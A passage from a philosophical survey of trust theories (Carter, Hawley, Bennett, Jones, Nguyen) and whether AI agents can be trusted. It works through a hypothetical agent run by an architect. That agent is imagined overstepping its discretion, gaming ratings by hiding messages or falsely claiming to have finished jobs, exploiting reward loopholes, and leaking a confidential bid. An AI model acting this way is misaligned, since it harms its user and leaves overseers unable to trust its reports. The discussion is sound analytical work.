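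Hieronymi says that the parents don't fully trust their son. She compares them to the doubter, who told a friend her secret but trusted less than the confident person did and suffered a smaller betrayal. Carter asks us to suppose that the confident person is certain of her friend for no good reason. She may think the betrayal more serious, but he denies that her irrational certainty makes it so. Even if the seriousness of a betrayal did depend on how strongly she believed in her friend, belief might be only one part of trust, and the doubter might have more of some other part. Hieronymi also notes that the son could fairly complain that his parents don't really trust him. Carter replies that the son could equally well thank them for trusting him so much when they had so little confidence in him. Hieronymi could answer that these thanks use "trust" in her looser sense of only taking a risk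 on someone. The thanks and the complaint would then both make sense, but they would be about different things.

Frost-Arnold, by contrast, counts the parents as trusting their son because they accept, in her sense, that he will bring the car back. Carter objects that if they buy extra insurance, they are planning for the possibility that he won't, yet they still trust him. He also objects that she can't separate good therapeutic trust from bad trust. Suppose the parents only want someone dependable to drive the car. Choosing a boy with a patchy record would then be foolish, although it might be sensible if they wanted to build trust. Frost-Arnold's evidential requirement only rules out trusting people we positively believe will fail, so it allows both choices.

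That second objection is a little unfair to Frost-Arnold, since she allows people to accept things for practical reasons, and only the parents who want to build trust have a practical reason for choosing this boy. But Carter adds that a good purpose doesn't guarantee good therapeutic trust. Some parents are better at it than others, and it would be useful to know what skill they have.

Jones suggested in 2004 that therapeutic trusters think the trustee *ought* to do as they have asked, whereas ordinary trusters are optimistic that he will. Carter offers counterexamples in both directions. In the first, a mafioso with a conscience but a weak will has agreed to kill an innocent man. He gives the job to his unreliable teenager, hoping to build trust between them, though he knows the teenager ought not to do it. In the second, a man whose arm hurts trusts an able-bodied friend to throw a life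 vest to someone who is drowning. He thinks the friend ought to throw it, but his trust is not therapeutic.

Carter thinks that therapeutic trusters can also be optimistic, if optimism is a matter of what people pay attention to. The parents may keep thinking of their son's good qualities, and of the times he did better than anyone expected, without believing he will bring the car back. This is close to what Jones said about optimism in 1996, so she may have given up more than she needed to.

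Carter proposes two kinds of therapeutic trust. When we trust people in the ordinary way and they do what we trusted them to do, the relationship usually gets a little stronger. Carter calls this default therapeutic trust and doesn't find it very interesting, because it has no aim of its own. If a colleague delivers a letter to the boss without reading it, our trust has succeeded whether or not we become better friends, just as an archer who hits the target succeeds even if nobody is impressed.

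In overriding therapeutic trust, by contrast, the parents' wish to get the car back safely counts against lending it to their son, but their wish to build trust overrides this. They aim to build trust *through* trusting successfully. Carter's example is a nephew whom you ask to look after your house. You fail if he throws a party and his guests steal things, or if he looks after the house but the two of you are no closer. You also fail if he looks after the house and comes to trust you more, but only because he spent the weekend reading false accounts of sacrifices you once made for him.

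The standards of competence and aptness also apply to therapeutic trust. A competent therapeutic truster can reliably build trust in this way in suitable conditions, and her trust is apt if it succeeds because of that competence. Two cases show what Carter means by suitable conditions. In both, you ask a troubled local teenager called Diane to babysit, hoping to start a bond of trust. In the first case, she has just been through something traumatic and temporarily can't form such a bond with anyone. In the second, she is open to forming one, but not with you, because she bears you a deep grudge and is only babysitting for the money. She looks after the children well in both cases, but you fail to build trust with her. Because the conditions were unsuitable, this failure doesn't show that you lack competence.

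The therapeutic truster also needs to choose a task of the right size. Carter imagines a chief executive who gives a junior employee an absurdly large responsibility, hoping that trust and then romance will follow. The employee will probably fail. A teenager asked to look after a small cactus for the weekend will probably succeed, but nobody's trust will grow much. Since the therapeutic truster has to judge the size of the task as well as everything an ordinary truster judges, Carter concludes that trusting well is harder for her and a greater achievement.

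Claire can now say that she trusts Joe with the £2,000, whatever she believes about the outcome. Her trust is overriding if she would have sent someone else had she cared only about paying the builder. It succeeds if the builder gets his money and she and Joe trust each other more as a result.

Carter seems to have narrowed the subject, however. He introduces therapeutic trust as trust that aims to make someone more trustworthy, but he ends with trust that aims to strengthen the bond between two people. In the second Diane case, babysitting makes her more trustworthy in general, yet Carter still counts it as a failure because she trusts you no more than before. Many parents would be delighted with such a result. If they lend a teenager the car for his own good, and he brings it back intact and becomes more responsible, they have got what they wanted even if he feels no warmer towards them.

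### The trustee's side

Carter thinks the truster and the trustee each have a disposition and each perform an act. Philosophers usually focus on the truster's act and the trustee's disposition, but the truster also has a competence at trusting, and the trustee also acts when she responds to trust. Carter therefore applies the three standards to both. A trustee succeeds if she takes care of things as entrusted, she is competent if she responds from a disposition to do so reliably, and her response is apt if she succeeds because of that disposition.

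Following Timothy Williamson, Carter compares cooperation between truster and trustee with practical reasoning. When we form beliefs, we try to fit our minds to the world, and when we act on our intentions, we try to fit the world to our minds. Practical reasoning goes as it should only if we end up with both knowledge and action. Similarly, a truster tries to fit her reliance to people who will respond to it, and a trustee tries to fit her response to that reliance. Their cooperation is at its best when both succeed through competence. If a visitor to a village of tricksters happens to trust the one honest inhabitant, things will go well, but all the credit belongs to the inhabitant.

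Carter uses this to make the aim of trust more demanding. Suppose a borrower repays a loan. If he was trying to cheat and repaid by accident, the lender's reliance succeeded but her trust did not. Carter thinks that in a sense her trust also fails if the borrower is trustworthy but repaid this time because a third party threatened him, since she wanted him to repay *through* his trustworthiness.

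This stricter standard creates a problem for Carter's earlier example. The curator kept faith with Pazzi because of a coin toss, not out of trustworthiness, so Pazzi's trust no longer seems to have succeeded. We therefore need another case of trust that is competent and successful but not apt. Suppose the three families had been praising a different woman with the same name, and the childminder who came to the house happened to be just as conscientious. She looks after the girl because she is conscientious, and the father chose her as carefully as anyone could, but his trust succeeded by luck.

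Fear is a more serious difficulty for Carter. His view of a single threat is plausible because the threat has nothing to do with the borrower's usual character, but some people keep all their commitments for years because they fear the consequences of breaking them. Whether trust in them succeeds depends on what trustworthiness is. If it is a disposition to avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, as Hawley thought, then a borrower who always pays on time out of fear shows it every month. Baier and Jones would say that he has never shown any. The same disagreement arises over the garage owner who charges fairly because he wants his customers to return. Carter can remain neutral about motives, or he can hold that nobody who acts from fear fulfils another person's trust, but it is hard to see how he could do both.

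### What the definition adds

Carter calls trust an attempt even though much of it is unchosen, as Baier insisted, and even when the truster is an infant. He argues that attempts needn't be intentional, since some get their aim from the function of whatever produces them. A heart has no intentions, but it is defective if it doesn't pump blood. Likewise, an infant may have gone wrong in some way if it trusts someone who neglects it. This account covers infants, but it makes the definition less informative, because an attempt of this kind is just anything that has a function and can fail to fulfil it.

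Carter gives a similar reply to Nguyen's view that trusting someone is largely a matter of not asking questions. He points out that an opera singer has to be silent in the right places, and that these silences are part of her performance. The comparison fits people who notice a question and choose not to ask it, but it is less clear that it fits people to whom the question never occurs.

The words "by means of reliance" bring back the dispute about whether Sarah trusted Anna, the friend she didn't ask to look after her cat. Sarah made no attempt that involved relying on Anna, so on Carter's definition she didn't trust her, although he could say that she would trust Anna if she needed to.

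The definition may also be too broad. Carter describes someone who has just moved to a new city and has to go away for the weekend. The kennels are full, and the only person she knows is the teenager downstairs, so she leaves her dog with him, though she would have chosen almost anyone else. Carter classes this as ordinary trust, because it succeeds if the boy looks after the dog. Hieronymi would say that she has entrusted the dog to him without trusting him, and Cogley would say that she is taking a gamble. In his earlier paper, Carter required trusters only to hope that the other person will take care of things and to run some real risk. If that is enough, the anxious stamp owner with a plane to catch trusts her neighbour after all. Carter could insist that she hasn't entrusted anything in the full sense, but he would then have to explain that sense without using the notion of trust, which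 his definition doesn't do.

For the same reason, Carter has less to say about betrayal than Baier or Hawley. If the childminder has a heart attack, the father's trust fails, just as it would if she had gone out to meet her boyfriend. But in the first case he would be wrong to feel betrayed. To tell the two failures apart, we have to know what she owed him or how she regarded him, and Carter leaves those questions to the other theorists.

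Philosophers who reject Carter's definition of trust could still use his standards, which Sosa had already applied to belief. Someone who thinks that trusting a childminder is believing that she will look after a child as agreed can say that the belief succeeds if it is true, which is exactly when Carter says the trust succeeds. Carter objects that good trusting differs from good believing, because more evidence always makes a belief better, while a parent who keeps gathering evidence on a nanny-cam trusts less and less. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that every well-supported belief in someone's reliability is trust. Hieronymi doesn't think so, since she denies that trusting a friend's word is like reading a thermometer. On her view, the parent might have an excellent belief that isn't the kind that counts as trust.

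Carter thinks his standards reveal a further difference between trust and reliance. In his view, whether reliance succeeds depends only on what the other person or thing does, while a mature truster also aims to choose well, which depends partly on her. But people can also choose well or badly when they rely on objects. A climber who inspects her ropes and picks a sound one hopes that it will hold and that she has judged it correctly, and her choice can be lucky, competent or apt in the same ways as the father's. Yet she can't trust the rope as he trusts the childminder. Carter leaves for future work whether anyone could trust an AI model in that way. To answer that question, or to explain why the climber can't trust her rope, we have to look at the trustee.

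## Whether firms and AI systems can meet the conditions

Many philosophers think that we can no more trust an AI system than a climber can trust her rope. They disagree about why, but their arguments usually have the same form:

1. It is fitting to trust something only if it can meet condition C.
2. No present AI system can meet C.
3. So it isn't fitting to trust any present AI system.

Depending on the theory of trust, C could be goodwill, responsiveness to being counted on, or the ability to take on commitments. The argument is valid in each case, but the more C requires, the easier it is to accept the second premise and the harder it is to accept the first. Most theorists agree that a trustee must be an agent of some kind, and almost no one thinks that calculators feel fondness for their owners. These two points can't be combined into an argument against trusting AI, because agency and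 fondness are different conditions.

### Three conclusions

Someone who tells a friend that she "can't trust" an AI system might mean that trusting it is impossible, so whatever she feels towards it isn't trust, just as a woman who holds a wedding ceremony with the Eiffel Tower isn't married to it. He might instead mean that she does trust the system but is mistaken about what kind of thing it is, like someone who resents a ladder for collapsing. Or he might mean that one could sensibly trust a system of this kind but this one hasn't earned it, like a babysitter with bad references.

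We can find out which he means by asking what would change his mind. If he thinks the system hasn't earned her trust, a long record of good work should make some difference. If he thinks it is like a tower or a ladder, which can't be trusted or betray anyone, no record would change his mind. We can also ask whether he thinks it makes sense to distrust the system. It makes sense to distrust the babysitter, but if the system is like a ladder, distrusting it is as much a mistake as trusting it. Alberto Giubilini makes a similar point on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. He says that in one sense we can't trust AI because it gets things wrong too often, and we should be cautiously distrustful. In another sense we can't trust it because it is a tool, and then we can't distrust it either.

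Even if the argument above is right, people can still trust AI systems. Hawley's definition of trust requires the truster to believe that someone has a commitment, and people can believe that a chatbot has one even if it doesn't. Similarly, a child who is afraid of a ghost is really afraid, even though there is no ghost for her fear to fit. Critics of trust in AI can therefore say that people do trust AI systems, but that this trust doesn't fit its object. This answers an objection discussed in Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), that the critics are denying attitudes some people really have.

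Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that people trust AI systems, but that this trust is misplaced because the systems aren't trustworthy. On his definition, trust in a crooked accountant and trust in a calculator are both misplaced, so we still have to decide whether present AI systems are more like the accountant or the calculator.

*Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents* (2025) sets out the objection that an artificial agent, like a calculator, is only inanimate code, so the concept of trust doesn't apply to it. We rely on our cars to get us around, but the concept applies to them no more than it does to rocks. This objection fails if trusting someone just means predicting what she will do. But suppose Jill knows only that Jack has done a certain task every time she asked. He may have done it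 only because he felt like it, and next time he may not. The paper concludes that a definition of trust has to include something like responsibility, which makes it much less clear that code can be trusted.

### Firms and states

Jones wrote in 1996, in a remark quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." By artificial agents she meant firms and government bodies, though the remark now seems to allow for trust in AI agents too. Firms and government bodies have wills, and so can have goodwill, only if we understand "will" generously. She would presumably have classed an email program as machinery.

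Firms still matter here because they test the first premise. If only a creature with feelings could meet C, it wouldn't be fitting to trust a hospital or a bank. Some philosophers accept this. According to Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Baier said in 2013 that her account of trust between persons couldn't easily cover organisations.

Hawley tentatively argued that we don't need to distinguish between trustworthy and merely reliable groups, because we would lose little by giving up the distinction. We might lose the difference between being told something and finding it out. When a person tells us something, she takes responsibility for its truth. We may learn just as much from her blushes or from what she says in her sleep, but talking nonsense in her sleep doesn't make her untrustworthy. Hawley thought that a group's statement is like a reading from a complicated machine.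 We can hold people responsible for designing and maintaining the machine properly, although none of them asserts what the dial shows.

We might also lose our right to resent groups. Hawley thought we could resent individuals instead, even when we don't know who they are. You can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door, but not the wind that blew litter into your garden. Similarly, you can resent the people who helped publish a misleading report. A propaganda agency is a harder case, because its staff may be doing their jobs well, but you can still resent those who set it up or keep it going.

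Hawley also suggested why we need the word "trustworthy" for people. The headteacher of the school next door lets the children out at noon, and the noise reminds Hawley to have lunch. If the headteacher keeps them in one day, she hasn't let Hawley down. People don't have to be reliable in every way that suits us, so we need a word for being reliable in the ways they do have to be. But we can require public institutions to be reliable in whatever ways matter to us, so "reliable" may be enough for them.

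In his reply, Bennett argues that groups can mislead us in a way that machines can't. Suppose a woman has heard that a local factory is polluting the river. She could have the waste water tested, study the figures the company gave to the regulator, or take the company's word that the river is clean. The waste water can't be trying to deceive her, but the company may have chosen its words to do so.

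Bennett is more sympathetic to Hawley's doubts about resentment. BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed eleven workers, and many people were angry with the company. But some philosophers think that when we resent a wrongdoer, we want him to feel the pain he has caused, and a company can't feel anything. A company that cuts corners also doesn't usually mean it personally. Others answer that companies can have a functional equivalent of guilt. Bennett leaves the matter open, because he thinks that being a proper target of resentment is a sign of agency and not a test for it. We can distinguish trust from reliance without appealing to resentment. A corrupt politician may rely on an anti-corruption office to be too incompetent to catch him, but he doesn't trust the office.

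On Bennett's account, a trustee must be able to make commitments, deliver on them, and respond to reasons that other people offer. Delivering on a commitment involves understanding what it requires in the circumstances. Companies make commitments when they sign contracts or run a factory that is subject to pollution limits. Trade unions respond to reasons when members argue with them about strategy. These abilities can't always be reduced to those of the members. We can go on trusting an institution after its staff have changed, and we can doubt one full of decent people because its bureaucracy always thwarts them.

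Clark also argues that organisations can have the abilities needed to respond to people who rely on them. But Alfano and Huijts, who apply Jones's definition to corporations and public bodies, point out that in practice nobody can respond to a person's dependence without knowing about it, and that information becomes less accurate each time someone passes it on. A bank may never learn that a family will lose their new house after a week's delay, even if the clerk who took their call understood this.

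If Bennett is right, C needn't include feelings. This gives only limited help to people who want to trust AI, because when a company responds to a reason, an employee has usually understood that reason. Al accepts that institutions and animals could respond to our trust, but denies that narrow AI systems, which are built for a limited range of tasks, can. To answer Al, one would have to show that a system can respond without people inside it who understand the reasons.

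### The human standard

Another objection to the first premise is that our relationships with AI are new, so we shouldn't judge them by what we want from each other. Al replies by asking what trust is for, drawing on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson about why people need the concept. Trust and trustworthiness help us cope with being vulnerable to one another. They can do this only if trustees respond to trust, so we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible.

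This argument needs another step, because a good lock also makes us less vulnerable without responding to anything. Al could say that locks deal only with dangers we have foreseen. If we don't know in advance what we will need, we have to depend on someone who can notice it then, such as Baier's plumber or babysitter. That is a good reason to want responsive trustees wherever we leave them some discretion. But people now give AI systems discretion too, so the argument depends heavily on whether those systems can respond.

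### An inbox and a calendar

Suppose Leila, an architect who works alone, gives an AI agent access to her inbox and calendar. The agent runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, and can send messages without showing them to her first. She tells it to answer routine messages, arrange her meetings and keep her mornings free for drawing. One day, while she is on a building site with no signal, a client writes that the planning committee has brought its meeting forward and he must see her before noon tomorrow.

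The agent could refuse him because Leila's mornings are for drawing. Instead it offers him half past eleven, moves a call that would have clashed, and leaves her a note explaining what it has done. This is an example of what Baier meant by taking care of something with discretion. The agent had several options, and the one it chose served the purpose of Leila's instructions better than following them to the letter would have.

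Discretion also has limits. If the agent read Leila's messages to her sister to find out whether she was free tomorrow, or cancelled a dentist's appointment because it thought her teeth could wait, it would be overstepping its discretion, as Baier's babysitter did when he painted the nursery purple. A company testing a new model before release might find that it too doesn't reliably stay within what people have authorised it to do.

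Greater ability doesn't fix this fault and may make it worse, since a more capable agent can do more outside its scope. The case also fits the babysitter comparison better than the ladder comparison. The company could discover the fault without settling whether the model wished anyone well, and it would be odd to say that a ladder had exceeded its authority. Someone who thinks AI systems are only tools could still call this a malfunction, but it would be a malfunction in something that people had given discretion, and the remedy would be a model that used its discretion better.

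An agent that stays within its limits doesn't necessarily meet Baier's condition, because it may have no choice. If Leila's email program won't let the agent delete anything, we learn as little from its deleting nothing as we do from a babysitter's good behaviour in front of a camera. We would learn more from cases where the easiest way to finish a job involves using something she hasn't entrusted to the agent, where nothing prevents the agent from using it, and where there is no sign that anyone is watching. The cases should also be varied and unfamiliar, since an agent could pass a familiar test by repeating what it did last time.

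Baier also required the trustee to be willing to look after what we leave with him. Such tests could show that the agent is willing if this means only that it keeps working towards what Leila wanted when nobody is making it do so. They couldn't show that her affairs matter to the agent, if willingness requires that.

### Kind words

An AI agent can easily *sound* as if it has goodwill. If Leila mentions that her father is in hospital, the agent may reply with great sympathy and offer to clear her week. Masotti thinks such replies mislead us because they would be good evidence of goodwill if they came from a person. He imagines that your car has broken down on a deserted road and two strangers offer to help. One is warm and concerned, and the other speaks in a monotone with a blank face. You would sensibly trust the warm one more, because people who feel compassion for someone's suffering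 usually want to relieve it.

Chatbots give compassionate-sounding replies fairly reliably when people tell them about their troubles. Masotti assumes that chatbots feel no emotion when they reply this way, partly because many researchers think that emotions involve the regulation of a living body. His argument doesn't need such a strong assumption. A chatbot built to be friendly would produce the same words whether or not it felt any emotion, so the words aren't evidence either way.

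Leila would have better evidence if the agent served her interests when it had something to lose by doing so. For example, if she dictated a furious message to a client at midnight, the agent might suggest waiting until morning, even though users tend to rate that suggestion poorly. Or it might tell her that another company's cheaper product would work just as well. Masotti says that companion chatbots such as Replika exist to sell subscriptions, which isn't what their users want from them. An agent that advised its user to cancel would at least show that not everything it did was meant to increase sales.

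Even this wouldn't settle whether the agent has goodwill, since its makers might have trained it to recommend cheaper products. Jones's early notion of goodwill was very broad and included conscientiousness, so a stable tendency to protect Leila's interests in all sorts of situations might come close to it. If goodwill means that the agent is fond of her or wants her to do well for her own sake, we would first need to know whether it wants anything, and we can't learn that from its good advice about products.

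### Being counted on

Jones's later account has a more specific requirement, that the agent be competent and treat the fact that Leila is counting on it as a compelling reason to do what she is counting on it to do. Masotti thinks present systems fail this condition because they are like calculators. We expect a calculator to give the right answer, but it doesn't treat our reliance on it as a reason to give one answer rather than another.

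The comparison with a calculator is less convincing for an agent that reads messages. We could ask such an agent to send a set of drawings many times, and in half of the trials add that Leila's fee depends on them and that she won't be able to check them. In those trials, it might check the attachments more carefully. It would be more impressive if we never mentioned her dependence and the agent inferred it from her calendar, which showed that she was about to board a long flight. A calculator can't do either. Al's claim was about narrow AI, and if an agent passed these tests, we would have a reason not to extend the claim to language models without further argument.

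Passing the tests would show that information about Leila's dependence changes what the agent does, but Jones requires that the agent treat her dependence as a reason. A sceptic could say that the agent had merely learned that people take more care when words like "fee" and "flight" appear. This explanation would be less plausible if the agent still passed after we changed the words, the setting and the kind of dependence, but the sceptic may want something that varied tests could not provide.

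*Some Circumstances* offers an argument of this kind, and it applies to ChatGPT as well as to simpler systems. Its steps are as follows:

1. Nobody can, even in principle, program an artificial agent with its own self, or with a simulation of one.
2. The agent therefore can't properly understand the words "I" and "me".
3. It can understand that an agent answering to a certain description is trusted, but it can't know that it *is* that agent.
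4. So it can't know that anyone trusts it.

A man who has lost his memory might read in the newspaper that a Mr Hall is looking after a neighbour's child this afternoon. He may fully understand the report and feel sorry for the child if Mr Hall forgets, but he won't fetch her unless he realises that he is Mr Hall.

The comparison also gives us a reason to doubt the argument. If Leila writes to a client, "My assistant will confirm the time", and the agent then confirms it, the agent has connected a description of the one being counted on with its own next action, which Mr Hall failed to do. The paper's answer would have to be that the agent acts as if it knew that it was the one described, without knowing it. That may be true, but it follows from the argument's first step, and the agent's behaviour gives us no independent reason to believe it.

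The argument may also rule out trusting companies, since it isn't obvious that a company has a first-person point of view either. Bennett gave good reasons not to treat a company's commitments simply as those of its employees, which counts against saying that the employees supply this point of view. So anyone who uses the argument against AI agents should explain why it doesn't apply to companies, or give up trusting companies as well.

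### Training a system to respond

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, accepts that trustees should respond to trust and proposes training AI systems to do so. He takes the idea from Pettit, who thought that people often prove reliable because they want others to think well of them. Chen rejects the easier method of giving robots the sort of face that people tend to trust, such as a baby face, because it makes a robot seem more trustworthy without making it so.

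Chen's proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The designers define the task by specifying five things: the situations the system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action will lead from one situation to another, a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function that scores what happens. The system then looks for the way of acting that earns the most reward over time. Chen would include other people's esteem in the reward function.

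His example is a system that helps lenders decide who should get credit. Lenders, financial institutions and informed outsiders such as economists would rate it, much as people rate restaurants. The designers would combine the ratings, giving more weight to raters who are themselves well regarded, and the system would use the result as a measure of how well it was doing as a trustee. The designers could also let the system observe a trustworthy human who does the same job, infer that person's apparent aims, and use them to improve the reward.

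This might well produce a better credit system, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would produce a responsive one. Jones objected to Pettit that a person can keep someone's good opinion without doing what she is counting on him to do. The waiter who forgot to lock the back door could blame the cleaner. If Leila rates her agent every evening, the agent can earn a good rating by answering an awkward message or by hiding it from her. Chen mentions that systems may exploit loopholes in their rewards, and says fairly that this is a problem for everyone who trains AI and not a reason to dismiss his proposal. But Jones's objection was to Pettit's theory, on which Chen bases his proposal, so the gap between being esteemed and being trustworthy is more than a loophole that better programming might close.

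It also matters whose esteem counts. Chen's list of raters doesn't include the people who apply for credit, although a wrong decision could hurt them badly. A system trained on lenders' ratings may learn to respond to lenders. On Jones's definition, someone can be trustworthy towards one person and not another, so the system could be trustworthy towards lenders while applicants would have no reason to trust it.

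Finally, Chen says that responding to trust requires a conscious awareness that one is being counted on. He argues that AI systems can have simple mental states about the world if they have sensors and the right sort of history. A credit system's states could be about bank statements, for example. But having a state about a bank statement is very different from being conscious that someone is counting on you, and the ratings don't supply that consciousness. Chen could drop this requirement, and then the tests with the drawings and the flight would be good evidence. If he keeps it, he still has to show how an AI system could meet it, which is the hardest part of his proposal.

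### Promises

On Hawley's account, trusting Leila's agent would be fitting only if it had commitments. Suppose a client asks for drawings by Friday, and the agent replies, "I'll send them on Friday morning", and does. It has behaved as if it had made a promise and kept it, but if the drawings hadn't arrived, the client would have expected Leila to apologise. A human assistant who had written the same message and broken the promise would herself have owed Leila, and perhaps the client, an apology.

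Bennett's three abilities let us ask more precisely what the agent lacks. It seems to do best at responding to reasons. If Leila tells it that a client's wife has died, it may stop chasing him for an unpaid bill and also postpone a site visit that she hadn't mentioned. Delivering on a commitment is harder, because the agent has to see what the commitment requires when circumstances change. If the client's office closes on Friday, it should send the drawings on Thursday.

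The ability to make commitments is the hardest condition to assess. The companies Bennett discusses take on obligations by signing contracts and accepting regulations, and nothing similar seems to bind the agent itself. But he also says that a group can be committed in the sense of upholding a value or pursuing a goal, and that this doesn't require mental states. If he is right, it seems we could say the same of an agent that protects Leila's mornings through months of changing demands.

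On his view, though, a trustee also has to act because of its commitment. Bennett imagines a friend who promises to meet him at the pub, forgets, and turns up only because she has made the same promise to somebody else. Her arrival is no evidence that he can trust her. To find out whether an AI agent acts on its commitments, we could wait until it has told a client that it will arrange a meeting at a particular time, then let it choose between that time and another that is equally convenient. We could also see whether it warns people early when it can't do what it said it would. If it keeps no record from one day to the next, it can't be guided on Friday by what it said on Monday. And an agent that agrees to every request would fail Hawley's standard for the same reason as the very nice person in her example who can't say no.

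Hawley also thought that people commit themselves by making assertions. If the agent tells Leila, "I've sent the drawings", it may be asserting something, or it may be producing a reading, as Hawley thought groups do. One reason to call it a reading is that no person chose the words. But suppose the agent often says that it has finished jobs when it hasn't, because users give better ratings to agents that say so. A faulty fuel gauge's errors don't depend on what its owner would like to hear. The agent's false reports would be closer to the statements of Bennett's company, which can choose its words to mislead, and they would be a reason to think that the agent is the kind of thing we can sensibly distrust. Pritchard (2026) concludes in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that we shouldn't trust the newer systems as sources.

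We may not need to decide whether the agent has commitments. Leila can't reasonably demand that a colleague be reliable in every way that would suit her, so it matters what the colleague has taken on. But she pays for the agent and doesn't have to worry that she is asking it for favours. Hawley's remark about public institutions seems to apply even better to the agent. If so, "reliable" covers most of what Leila wants, and talk of commitments adds little except a reminder that somebody, perhaps the company that sold her the agent, has promised her something.

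### Betrayal

Suppose the agent forwards Leila's confidential bid for a contract to a rival firm. She is furious, and it replies that it is deeply sorry. Giubilini thinks it makes sense to feel betrayed only by someone who is responsible for what they do, and that most of us assume responsibility requires human-like autonomy and consciousness. He doubts we will ever agree on what those are. If he is right, we may not agree on whether it makes sense for Leila to feel betrayed, even if we know everything about how the agent works.

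Chen argues that the more vulnerable we are to AI systems, the more likely we are to feel betrayed when they fail, and the less plausible it is that we are merely relying on them. The first claim may be true, but it is only about what people will feel. People who live in the path of tornadoes are extremely vulnerable to them, yet Chen admits that nobody resents a tornado. He adds that AI systems, unlike tornadoes, have states that are about things in the world. This difference is important, but a chess program also has states about the position on the board, and we don't feel betrayed when it loses.

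Leila can learn very little from the agent's apology. Masotti imagines a friend who has gossiped about you and says in a flat voice that she is sorry and won't do it again. You would doubt her, because a person who feels guilty usually shows it and is more likely to change. The agent can express guilt as fluently as it expresses compassion, so Leila should look at what it does next. If it asks the rival to delete the bid, tells her what else it has forwarded and never does it again, then it has something like the functional equivalent of guilt that some philosophers attribute to companies. Whether Leila can properly resent the agent depends on whether that equivalent is enough, and philosophers disagree about this even for companies.

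Leila could follow Hawley's advice and look for people to resent, such as those who sold her an agent they knew was careless with confidential files. On Bennett's view, she could have trusted the agent even if it can't betray her, since he doesn't make resentment the test of trust. But on Holton's view, a readiness to feel betrayed is part of trust, so if it makes no sense to feel betrayed by the agent, she was wrong to trust it.

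### Taking care of things as entrusted

Carter's condition is the easiest for an AI agent to meet. If Leila's trust succeeds whenever the agent looks after her inbox and calendar as entrusted, then an agent that behaves as if it meets the condition does meet it. She would need evidence that it does the job well and not by luck. But Carter also says that in a sense a truster wants things to go well *through* the trustee's trustworthiness. If success requires this, we have to say what trustworthiness is, and the other conditions apply again.

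The second premise is therefore very plausible if C is affection or the capacity to betray someone, but much less plausible if C is using discretion well or taking account of someone's dependence.

| Condition | Behaving as if it were met | What meeting it would add | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care with discretion (Baier) | Departs from the letter of an instruction to serve its purpose, and leaves other things alone | Willingness to look after what was entrusted, without anything forcing it to | Unfamiliar tasks in which overstepping would be easy, useful and apparently unobserved |
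| Goodwill (Baier, early Jones) | Sympathetic replies and helpful offers | A favourable disposition towards the user herself | Advice that serves her at a cost to the agent's ratings or its maker's sales; not its tone |
| Responsiveness to being counted on (later Jones) | Takes more care when told that someone depends on it | Treating her dependence as a reason; for some, knowing "I am the one she trusts" | Trials that change only her dependence, including some where the agent has to work it out |
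| Commitment (Hawley, Bennett) | Says what it will do and then does it | Being bound by what it said and, for Bennett, acting because of it | Whether earlier undertakings decide later choices; early warnings; refusing what it can't do |
| Liability to betray (Holton) | Fails someone, then apologises | Responsibility for the failure, and perhaps the ability to feel guilt | Repair and lasting change, though these may not settle it |
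| Taking care as entrusted (Carter) | Does the job well | Nothing on the neutral reading; trustworthiness on the stricter one | Results over many varied tasks, and signs that skill explains them |

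## Accounts of trust that do not require a moral agent

Some defenders of trust in AI systems change the conditions written for people, such as having goodwill, instead of trying to show that Leila's agent meets them. On their accounts, she can trust the agent whatever turns out to be true of its mind.

### Not stopping to ask

According to Nguyen, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. He models this attitude on Holton's account of resolutions. Someone who resolves to run every morning intends to run, and also intends not to let rain or a warm bed change her mind. Similarly, in Nguyen's view, someone who trusts a thing is disposed to accept immediately that it will do its job, and to dismiss questions about whether she should accept this. The second disposition distinguishes her from someone who simply hasn't questioned it yet.

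Suppose that for the first month Leila reads everything the agent has sent and rings clients to check the times of meetings. By the spring she looks at her calendar and goes to her meetings without checking. She relied on the agent just as much in the first month, but she trusts it in Nguyen's sense only now. This trust can survive an occasional doubt. If a meeting appears at three in the morning, she will query it and go on accepting the rest. She would no longer trust the agent if any small oddity were enough to make her start checking again.

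Nguyen's best evidence that there is such an attitude is his own experience of a car crash. Another driver lost control on a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of other drivers' goodwill and relied on them as much as before, but he couldn't stop being suspicious of them. It is hard to explain his loss of trust if we define trust by what we think of other people's motives.

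Beginning rock climbers have the opposite difficulty. They know modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, but they still worry. The climbing trainer Arno Ilgner has them jump repeatedly from just above their last anchor point until it bores them, then from a little higher. Nguyen says their evidence about the rope eventually turns into a confidence they no longer notice. He thinks the drama student who falls backwards into a ring of people is more like the beginner, because she is still learning to trust.

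Nguyen's account also covers small children, as Baier required. His toddler eats whatever Nguyen hands him, and can do so without thinking about goodwill or commitments. The account also leaves room for distrust, which Nguyen treats as an actively questioning attitude. He trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and neither trusts nor distrusts the average hiking path, where he walks without worrying but starts watching his feet if it gets bumpy.

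People need this attitude because they can't check everything they depend on, but it leaves them as open to mistakes as to help. Nguyen points out that Google Search is built from modules made by thousands of researchers and institutions, and that these can change without users knowing. The company behind Leila's agent might likewise replace the underlying model overnight. She would probably go on trusting the agent, though she came to trust it when it ran on a different model. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they eagerly build each new device into their lives without considering what it might expose them to.

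On this account, Leila can trust her agent in the same way she can trust her stairs. Baier was interested in the discretion that plumbers and babysitters have, and this account doesn't require the trusted thing to have any.

### Whether a rope can betray anyone

Nguyen accepts Baier's view that a readiness to speak of betrayal is a sign of trust, so he has to explain how a rope could betray anyone. He begins with parts of ourselves, such as the memory or shaking hands that people say have betrayed them. They say this even though a memory can't promise anything. Nguyen thinks the reaction is so sharp because the memory had been working as part of the person, and she now finds it failing the rest of her. He calls this alienation and describes it as a type of betrayal, "or at least close neighbor" of it.

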